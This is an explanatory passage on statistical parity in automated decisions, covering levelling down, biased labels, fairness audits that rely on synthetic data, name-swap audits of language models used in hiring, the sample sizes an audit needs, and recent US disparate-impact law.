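The decision-maker in the example could also achieve parity by rejecting half of A's high scorers, so that the rule selects 30% of each group. This change, which philosophers call levelling down, benefits nobody in B, but it satisfies parity as fully as helping B would.

| Selection rate | Error rate, A | Error rate, B | True positive rate, A | True positive rate, B | Change in credit score, A | Change in credit score, B |
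|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 60%, B 30% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.63 | +18 | +9 |
| 30% of each | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.63 | +9 | +9 |
| 45% of each | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.71 | +13.5 | −6.75 |
| 60% of each | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.79 | +18 | −22.5 |

All three versions of parity have the same average error rate across the two groups, 0.29, because rejecting a high scorer in A adds as many errors as selecting a low scorer in B. A developer who searches for the most accurate model that satisfies parity could therefore end up with any of them. The version that rejects more of A is the best of the three for credit scores, but both groups do at least as well without parity.

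Whether levelling down is objectionable depends on what the decision-maker is distributing. A university with places for 45% of its applicants cannot admit more of one group without admitting fewer of the other, so some loss to A is unavoidable if rates are to be equalised. A hospital that can treat every patient who would benefit cannot use scarcity to justify withholding treatment to equalise rates.

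A decision-maker can avoid levelling down by raising the lowest selection rate instead of closing the gap. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) compares these two aims in simulations based on American credit data, in which 88% of applicants were white and 12% were Black. The lender gained 1 unit from a repaid loan and lost 5 from a default. Repayment and default changed credit scores by the amounts used in the example above, and a refusal lowered them by 50 points.

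When the lender put more weight on closing the gap, it lent to more Black applicants, but it also raised the credit score it required from white applicants from about 600 to 700. When it put more weight on the worse-off group's approval rate instead, the requirement for white applicants hardly changed, and the lender could also benefit. After one round of loans had changed people's scores, for every policy that gave fairness a weight below about 0.19, some fairer policy was at least as good for both the lender and the worse-off group, and better for at least one of them. Closing the gap brought the lender no such benefit, because it lost more by turning away creditworthy white applicants than it gained from the additional loans to Black applicants.

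Better results for the lender do not prove that borrowers are better off. Valdrighi and colleagues also simulated an extreme case in which default lowers a score and nothing raises it. Lending to more Black applicants then reduced their chances of repaying future loans. The lender's accuracy still improved because, after these defaults, more of the applicants it rejected would not have repaid.

### Gaps inside and across groups

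A group's selection rate is an average, and equal averages can hide large differences between smaller groups, such as combinations of sex and race. Dwork and colleagues showed how an advertiser could exploit this. Suppose the law protects people with HIV, a fifth of whom have AIDS. An advertiser who wants to reach people with AIDS could show an advertisement to all of them, to nobody else with HIV, and to a fifth of people without HIV. People with and without HIV would then see the advertisement at the same rate, one in five.

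A regulator could require parity for every combination of sensitive attributes, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 groups, many of them too small to estimate a selection rate reliably. Requiring parity for every possible subset would include subsets of one person, so everybody would need the same chance of selection. Somebody therefore has to decide which subsets matter, because the definition of parity does not specify them.

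Dwork and colleagues proposed starting from individuals instead. Their rule requires a measure of how different any two people are for the task in question. The difference between two people's chances of selection may not exceed this measure, so similar people receive similar treatment. This prevents a decision-maker from arbitrarily choosing the wrong members of a group. They described finding an acceptable measure as one of the most challenging parts of the approach.

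Treating similar people similarly also conflicts with parity when the groups differ. If the test score measures similarity in the example, a rule must treat everyone with the same score alike, and it can reach parity only by ignoring the score.

Dwork and colleagues still saw a reason to keep parity. In one case they describe, a lender divides people by credit score and shows the lower scorers an advertisement with worse terms. The lower scorers include almost all members of a minority and a small fraction of the majority. A hostile lender could replace the advertisement with an offensive one and lose nearly all its minority customers but few others, while still treating people with similar scores alike. Parity would prevent this. Their compromise requires parity between the minority and majority groups and similar treatment of similar people within each group, but relaxes similar treatment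 across groups. The rule that selects 60% of each group in the example satisfies this compromise, because people in the same group with the same score have the same chance of being selected.

### When the labels are biased

Most of these objections assume that Y is accurate. If the labels understate one group's success, some apparent mistakes under parity may be correct decisions. Makhlouf and colleagues describe several labels that may have this kind of bias. An American tool for predicting child maltreatment relies partly on hotline calls, and people report non-white families far more often than white ones. Another system predicts a patient's future health spending from past spending, which was lower for African Americans than for white people.

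Researchers disagree about how much of the conflict between fairness and accuracy comes from biased labels. Valdrighi and colleagues cite Zhao and Gordon among those who attribute the conflict to real differences between groups, and Wick and colleagues (2019) among those who attribute it to labels biased against the disadvantaged group.

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, asked whether a fairness requirement can lead a learner to the correct rule. In their model, the best rule selects the same share of both groups and makes mistakes at the same rate in each, so the true base rates are equal. The training data misrepresent group B because some records of its successful members are missing, some of their labels are wrongly recorded as unfavourable, or both. The learner looks for the rule that makes the fewest errors on these data while meeting a fairness requirement.

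Equal opportunity recovers the correct rule in all these cases, provided that the labels are not too noisy and group A is large enough. The flaws affect successful members of B at random, so the correct rule still selects the same share of them and satisfies equal opportunity on the flawed data. Equal opportunity also stops the learner from rejecting all of B, because the learner would then have to reject all of A too and make many more errors.

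Enforcing parity on data with missing records can create unequal selection rates in the real population. Suppose that half of each group is qualified, the correct rule selects exactly the qualified people, and half of the records of B's qualified people are missing. Only a third of B's remaining records belong to qualified people, so the correct rule selects half of A and a third of B in these data. To satisfy parity, a learner with many more records from A would keep its correct decisions for A and accept a quarter of B's unqualified people. In the real population, it would then select 50% of A and 62.5% of B, whereas the correct rule would select 50% of each.

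Blum and Stangl state that parity also fails when the data contain only mislabelled records, but they give no worked case, and the claim does not follow from their model. Changing a label does not change anybody's features. The correct rule still selects the same share of both groups in the flawed data and therefore satisfies parity. Repeating their argument with parity in place of equal opportunity gives the same condition for success:

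(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[1 − 2η − 2ν(1 − η)] > 0.

Here r is B's share of the population, η is the error rate of the correct rule, and ν is the share of B's favourable labels that appear in the data as unfavourable.

For example, suppose B is 30% of the population, half of each group is qualified, the correct rule never errs, and 60% of B's qualified people are wrongly labeled unqualified. The correct rule then appears wrong on 9% of the records. Rejecting all of B and treating A correctly appears wrong on only 6%, so a learner with no fairness requirement does that. Under parity, a learner that rejects all of B must also reject all of A, which appears wrong on 41% of the records, so it chooses the correct rule instead.

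Blum and Stangl also tested a form of label parity. They gave favourable records in B more weight until the weighted share of favourable labels matched A's.

| Requirement | Records missing | Labels wrong | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Recovers | Recovers | Recovers |
| Equalized odds | Recovers | Fails | Fails |
| Label parity by weighting | Recovers | Recovers | Can fail |
| Prediction parity | Fails | Recovers | Can fail |

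Every success depends on the model's assumptions, and most also require limits on noise and group size. The entry for prediction parity with wrong labels follows from the calculation above and differs from Blum and Stangl's conclusion.

Label parity can fail as a remedy when two flaws in the data cancel out. Suppose group B has 200 people, of whom 50 are qualified. If 100 of the 150 unqualified people are missing from the data and 25 of the 50 qualified people have the wrong label, 25 of the remaining 100 records have a favourable label. Group A also has a rate of 25%, so label parity already holds and the weights change nothing. But half of the qualified people in B are labelled as unqualified, so the correct rule fits B's records no better than a rule that rejects the whole group.

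These results support parity only under narrow conditions. Imposing it can correct for errors in the labels if the groups' true base rates are equal and the errors occur at random among B's successful members. If the true base rates differ, the best rule usually violates parity, so imposing parity cannot recover that rule.

A developer can sometimes check whether random mislabelling could explain a gap in base rates. In the example population, the base rate is 0.56 for A and 0.38 for B. If B's true rate were also 0.56, about 32% of B's successes would have to be mislabelled as failures. But 80% of B's high scorers have a favourable label. If 32% of their successes had been mislabelled at random, their true success rate would be 0.80/0.68, or about 118%, which is impossible, so random mislabelling cannot explain the whole gap.

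The errors could instead be concentrated among B's low scorers. If 46% of them actually succeed, the base rates are equal, and equal opportunity would be misleading too. According to the records, the rule that selects all high scorers finds 63% of B's successful people, but it would find only 43%, because most of the unrecorded successes would be people it rejects. Hardt and colleagues therefore advise developers to examine the label carefully before relying on their criteria.

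### Unequal opportunities and policy goals

Labels can also be accurate and still reflect the effects of injustice. If B's members score lower because they attended worse schools, their lower rate of success may be real. Dwork and colleagues describe a philosophy of affirmative action which holds that measured ability understates the potential of people who lacked the resources to develop it. On this view, a decision-maker should compare the strongest members of one group with those of the other, even if their scores differ. Selecting the same share from the top of each group puts this into practice.

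If parity is justified as a way to change the population, the justification depends on what happens after selection. Liu and colleagues mention a model by Hu and Chen (2018) in which imposing parity in a temporary labour market leads to a fair long-term outcome in the permanent one. In their own lending model, the same requirement can leave a group worse off. The result depends on whether selection improves people's prospects, as a first job may do by giving them experience, or leaves them with a debt they cannot repay.

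A legislature may also want equal representation for its own sake. Makhlouf and colleagues treat whether there is a regulation to enforce as one factor in choosing a fairness criterion. Under such a policy, the public can decide to accept the lost profit, and the bound on errors is not an objection to the goal. *Relative notions of fairness*, a textbook chapter on inequality between groups, discusses the moral reasons for objecting to such differences separately from the statistics that measure them.

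We cannot tell from statistics alone which of these justifications applies. Hardt and colleagues show this with two imaginary populations. In one, the best predictor uses a feature that reveals a person's group but does not directly affect whether they repay a loan, such as the language they speak at home. In the other, it uses income, which does affect repayment. The groups, labels and predicted scores have the same joint distribution in both populations, so parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds give the same result in both, although many people would consider only the first predictor unfair.

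Statistical parity also doesn't specify what selected people need to benefit. In the lending example, B's average credit score falls because low scorers repay only 20% of the time. If the bank offered advice or easier terms that raised their repayment rate to 70%, lending to 60% of each group would increase the average score by 18 points in A and about 11 in B.

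## How to test a claim of parity

A claim that a model satisfies parity is factual, so an auditor can check it whether or not parity is the right goal. The auditor needs a sample of real people, with each person's features, group and decision from the model, but doesn't need labels.

### Choosing training and test data

A developer can train a model on real or synthetic records and test it on either, which gives four designs:

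| Training data | Test data | What the measured gap describes |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | An ordinary model's gap, for comparison |
| Synthetic | Synthetic | The model's gap in an artificial population |
| Synthetic | Real | The model's gap among people like those in the test set |
| Real | Synthetic | How well synthetic records can replace real ones in an audit, if the auditor also knows the real gap |

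A parity gap measured on synthetic records carries over to real people if the developer changed only the labels. If the developer assigned the sensitive attribute at random, the result doesn't carry over, because any rule that ignores the attribute will then pass the test, even if it has a gap on real people.

The parity gap that matters is that of a classifier trained on synthetic records and tested on real ones. In the FairGAN experiment, this test showed that a gap of about 16 percentage points remained when the sensitive attribute was assigned at random.

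For the result to be reliable, the auditor has to withhold the test records from both the generator and the classifier, draw them from the population where the model will be used, and apply the threshold the decision-maker will use. The developer should repeat the test on several generated datasets, because the gap can vary between them. The developer should also report accuracy beside the gap, since a model that ranks people at random has a small gap too.

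### Whether synthetic test sets reproduce real gaps

In *An Analysis of the Deployment of Models*, Pereira, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2021) made synthetic versions of the Adult and COMPAS data with three differentially private generators. They trained classifiers on the synthetic data and tested each one on both synthetic and real records. The classifiers tended to be less fair on the real records, which was an early warning about testing on synthetic data.

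Checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem with one of the generators, PrivBayes. Its classifiers had an AUROC 0.02 to 0.19 higher on real records than on synthetic ones, but they were less fair on real records in every experiment except those on Adult with the strongest privacy setting.

Pereira and colleagues also found that a generator can create a parity gap. After they relabelled COMPAS with a method by Kamiran and Calders, a classifier trained on the relabelled real records predicted reoffending for 49% of Black people and 46% of white people. A classifier trained on a synthetic copy of those records, generated by PrivBayes, predicted it for 59% of Black people and 30% of white people.

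Bhanot, Baldini and colleagues (2022) reported a different distortion in *Downstream Fairness Caveats with Synthetic Healthcare Data*. Their generator cut Black patients' share of an intensive-care dataset from 9.89% to 6.53% and raised white patients' share from 71.17% to 75.48%. This leaves fewer records for learning about the smaller group or measuring how it is treated. In a heart disease dataset, a classifier trained on real records had nearly equal true positive rates for men and women, but training on synthetic records made the rates less equal. Bhanot and colleagues did not measure parity because some diseases are more common in one group.

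Researchers have more recently tried to make synthetic audits reliable. Yuan and Wang (2025), in *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, proposed that an auditor fit a private generator to the real data, keep only its output, and delete the originals. Hackers then have less to steal, and the auditor can still test future models. They tested this approach on models that other people had tuned on real data, measuring each model's gap between the sexes on the real records and on 100 synthetic datasets.

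| Dataset and model | Parity gap, real records | Parity gap, synthetic records |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, random forest | 0.1933 | 0.0114 |
| Adult, nearest neighbours | 0.1721 | 0.0046 |
| Adult, logistic regression | 0.0139 | 0.0047 |
| COMPAS, random forest | 0.1310 | 0.0809 |
| Diabetes, random forest | 0.0135 | 0.0015 |

Yuan and Wang concluded that synthetic data generally preserve fairness properties "with a reasonable degree of accuracy" because the average error across six fairness measures was below 0.1 for every model. But 0.1 is more than half of the largest gap in the table, and an average below 0.1 can include larger individual errors. For the random forest on Adult, an auditor with only the synthetic records would have reported a gap of 1 percentage point when the real one was 19.

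The random forest was the same in both tests, so the difference must come from the records. The bound on the real gap implies that the distances between real and synthetic features, summed over men and women, averaged at least 0.18. The generator belongs to the MST family, which preserves only the relationships between pairs of columns that form a tree. This probably weakened the link between sex and the features the model uses. Yuan and Wang report that making the generator preserve the link between S and Y improved the measurements. But the links between S and the features matter more for parity.

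### Combining two partial datasets

Often no single dataset contains everything an audit needs. A bank may know its applicants' savings and occupations but not their race, while a census records occupation and race but not savings. Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Internal Data*, join two such datasets through the column they share. In the simplest version, the method draws an occupation, then separately draws the bank's other columns and a race from people with that occupation.

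This assumes that, within an occupation, race is independent of everything else the bank records. If V is the shared column, the gap that the audit measures is

Σ P(Ŷ=1 | V=v) [P(V=v | S=A) − P(V=v | S=B)],

where the sum runs over the values of V. The audit therefore captures only the part of the gap that V explains.

Ramineni and colleagues split each of the Adult, COMPAS and German Credit datasets in two, rejoined the parts in this way and with two related methods, and tested decision trees on the result. Many measurements were close to the real ones. The ratio of selection rates was off by as little as 0.002 for sex on Adult and 0.000 for race on COMPAS. Errors were larger for race on Adult and for age on German Credit.

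The choice of shared column may have helped. One used on Adult was family relationship, whose values include "husband" and "wife". A less informative column can hide almost the whole gap. Suppose that 60% of group A and 40% of group B in the example population live in the north of a city, and that within each group, test scores don't depend on where people live. Then 48% of northerners and 42% of southerners score high. For the rule that selects high scorers, the joined data give a gap of 0.06 × 0.2 = 0.012, compared with a real gap of 0.30.

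Ramineni and colleagues suggest that future work could calculate every gap consistent with the two datasets. In this example, the gap could be anywhere from 0.86 in A's favour to 0.74 in B's, so the two datasets do not show which group the rule favours. The figure of 0.012 comes almost entirely from the assumption.

### Groups that lose more accuracy

Replacing real training data with synthetic data may reduce accuracy more for one group than another, which a parity score would not show. In *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) measured this loss on nearly 490,000 white and Black people from a US census survey. They trained classifiers to predict income, using either real or synthetic records, and tested both kinds on real people's records. The table shows the drop in AUROC, in hundredths. A smaller ε means stronger privacy.

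| Generator | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, ε = 1 | 1.20 | 1.56 | 2.04 | 1.91 |
| PrivBayes, ε = 10 | 1.36 | 1.60 | 2.41 | 1.80 |
| GreedyBayes, no privacy limit | 3.06 | 2.93 | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| MST, ε = 10 | 7.89 | 10.37 | 8.05 | 9.97 |

Black people usually lost more than white people of the same sex, though with MST the larger difference was between men and women. In experiments on artificial populations, Andrey and colleagues identified two causes whose effects add together. A generator has fewer records of a small group to learn from, and the data contained about ten white people for each Black person. A generator may also be too simple for a group whose features are related in more complicated ways. Privacy noise increased the losses for small groups.

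Fitting a separate generator to each group helped in some cases and hurt in others. With AIM at ε = 10, it reduced Black women's loss from 1.27 to 0.75, but with MST it nearly doubled Black men's loss, from 8.05 to 15.91.

The same problem affects synthetic test sets. With AIM at ε = 1, the average total variation distance between real and synthetic pairs of columns was 0.029 for white men and 0.086 for Black men. A selection rate measured on synthetic records is likely to be less reliable for the smaller group.

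### What random assignment does test

Random assignment of S can't show whether a model satisfies parity on real people, but it can show whether the model uses S directly. Write r(x, s) for the probability that a model selects a person with features x in group s. When S is random, the gap is

Σ Q(X=x) [r(x, A) − r(x, B)].

When group is assigned at random, the difference between groups in the model's rate of positive answers estimates the average effect of changing people's group and nothing else about them. Opposite effects on different people can cancel out in this average, so it is better to give the model two copies of each application that differ only in group and compare the answers.

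Swapping S in this way answers a different question from parity, and the two tests can disagree in both directions. The rule that selects all high scorers passes the swap test and fails parity. A rule that also selects three sevenths of B's low scorers satisfies parity but fails the swap test, because it treats low scorers differently by group:

| Rule | Gap with S assigned at random | Gap on real people |
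|---|---|---|
| Select all high scorers | 0 | 0.30 |
| Also select three sevenths of B's low scorers | −0.24 | 0 |

Researchers widely use the swap test on language models, usually by changing the name on a job application. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports an audit of 14 models, from GPT-3.5 to recent frontier models. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of résumés with names typical of Black or white people, and 13 of the models also judged 48,048 pairs with male or female names. Only one model favoured the white names, and it favoured the male names too. Models that favoured Black names also tended to favour female ones.

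The pattern differs from the one in Bertrand and Mullainathan's 2004 study, in which they sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names, a difference of about 3.2 percentage points.

An audit that changes only the name on a résumé does not establish how often a model would select real Black and white applicants, because their résumés differ in other ways too. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews evidence that models can pick up on these other differences. The prose of résumés reveals demographic identity even after identifying details are removed, and dialect alone can change a model's decisions.

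The result of an audit also depends on how the auditor asks the question. The same review describes a preregistered study in which Vohra and Ravikiran changed only the names on applications for jobs, loans and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Asking a model to rank applicants instead of rating them had effects about as large as changing the names did.

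### How many decisions an auditor needs

If an auditor observes n_A decisions about group A and n_B about group B, and the true selection rates are p_A and p_B, the standard error of the measured gap is

√[p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B].

For the rule that selects 60% of A and 30% of B, this gives:

| People in each group | Standard error | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.095 | ±0.19 |
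| 500 | 0.030 | ±0.06 |
| 5,000 | 0.009 | ±0.02 |

The smaller group usually limits the precision. If B makes up 2% of applicants, a random sample must contain 250,000 people to include 5,000 from B, so sampling each group separately requires fewer people.

An auditor who can look inside a model might need fewer of its decisions to estimate its parity gap. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested this on 1,650 small classifiers with known parity gaps. They trained neural networks to estimate a classifier's gap from 4 to 100 of its responses, with varying access to its internal calculations.

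With a reasonably large estimating network, more responses reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Enlarging the network reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more access to the model reduced it by 0.01 to 0.03. The small effect of access makes sense because a parity gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see. These figures come from the best of 64 runs, so an auditor with one attempt would probably see larger errors.

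The auditor's access to the model matters more if the developer might cheat. In a second experiment, a dishonest developer sometimes returned the model's answer to a different query. When the auditor could see only yes-or-no decisions, detection was no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.50. Detection improved when the auditor could see the model's raw scores and internal layers.

### Selection rates in law

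American employment law does not require equal selection rates, but unequal rates can support a claim of disparate impact. The best-known threshold is the four-fifths guideline, under which a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* traces to a joint decision by four federal bodies in 1978. In the example, the ratio of selection rates is 0.30/0.60 = 0.5 on real people and 1 on synthetic records with a random S.

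New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools. Auditors divide each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, comparing groups by sex, by race and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, but employers must publish a summary of the audit. The city's 2023 rules let an auditor use test data when there are too few past decisions, provided the summary explains why and describes where the data came from.

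Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact claims a lower priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Uniform Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. The office objected that liability for unequal outcomes alone may push employers into race-conscious decisions, according to Clark Hill's *DOJ Opinion on EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines* (2026). A developer who sets a lower pass mark for one racial group to reach parity is making such a decision.

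Several agencies have since changed their rules or policies:

- In July, the Education Department rescinded its disparate-impact rule, as ABC News reported in *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).
- From July 31, the Office of Personnel Management removed the Uniform Guidelines from the rules for federal hiring.
- In August, the Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.
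- In October, a plan by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) to withdraw the guidelines went to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.
- In December, the EEOC voted 2–1 to stop collecting employers' reports on their workers' race and sex, which it had used for six decades to look for discrimination, as Hsu (2026) reported in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*.

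Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* notes that the June opinion binds only the EEOC, is not a court ruling, and does not change legislation. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate Constitution* (2026) adds that private claims and claims under state law remain possible. Employers therefore still have a reason to measure selection rates, and vendors of hiring tools to advertise good ones.

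### How a synthetic score can mislead

Suppose a vendor sells a hiring tool that selects everyone with a high test score. The vendor generates records with a random S, tests the tool on 10,000 held-out records, and reports that it selects 45% of each group, with a margin of error of 2 percentage points. The vendor adds that the tool easily passes the four-fifths guideline, satisfies equalized odds on the same records, and gives the same answer when an applicant's stated group is changed. The vendor can also report that the tool is 80% accurate on real people.

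Each of these measurements is correct, but the tool selects 60% of real applicants from A and 30% from B. An employer who reads the report will probably assume that the selection rates describe applicants. The following disclosures would correct that impression:

| Disclosure | What it would show here |
|---|---|
| The population behind the selection rates | Synthetic records |
| How the vendor produced S | By a coin toss that ignored the features |
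| Balanced error rate when guessing the group from the features | 0.35 for real people, 0.50 for synthetic records |
| The test's result for a rule known to discriminate | No gap |
| Selection rates and group sizes among real people | 60% and 30% |

The check with a rule known to discriminate works like a positive control. The auditor trains a classifier to guess people's group from real features, then selects everyone it places in group A. This rule should produce a large gap in selection rates between groups. If the gap vanishes on the vendor's test data, the test cannot detect discrimination through proxies, and a good score for the hiring tool is not evidence of fairness. The control also detects generators that blur group differences by accident, as the one in Yuan and Wang's experiment seems to have done.

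A vendor can publish parity results for real applicants while protecting their privacy. The audit has to release only four numbers: the counts of selected and rejected people in each group. Each applicant appears in only one count, so adding random noise of about one person to each count is enough for differential privacy at ε = 1. With 5,000 applicants in each group, this noise typically changes a selection rate by about 0.02 percentage points.
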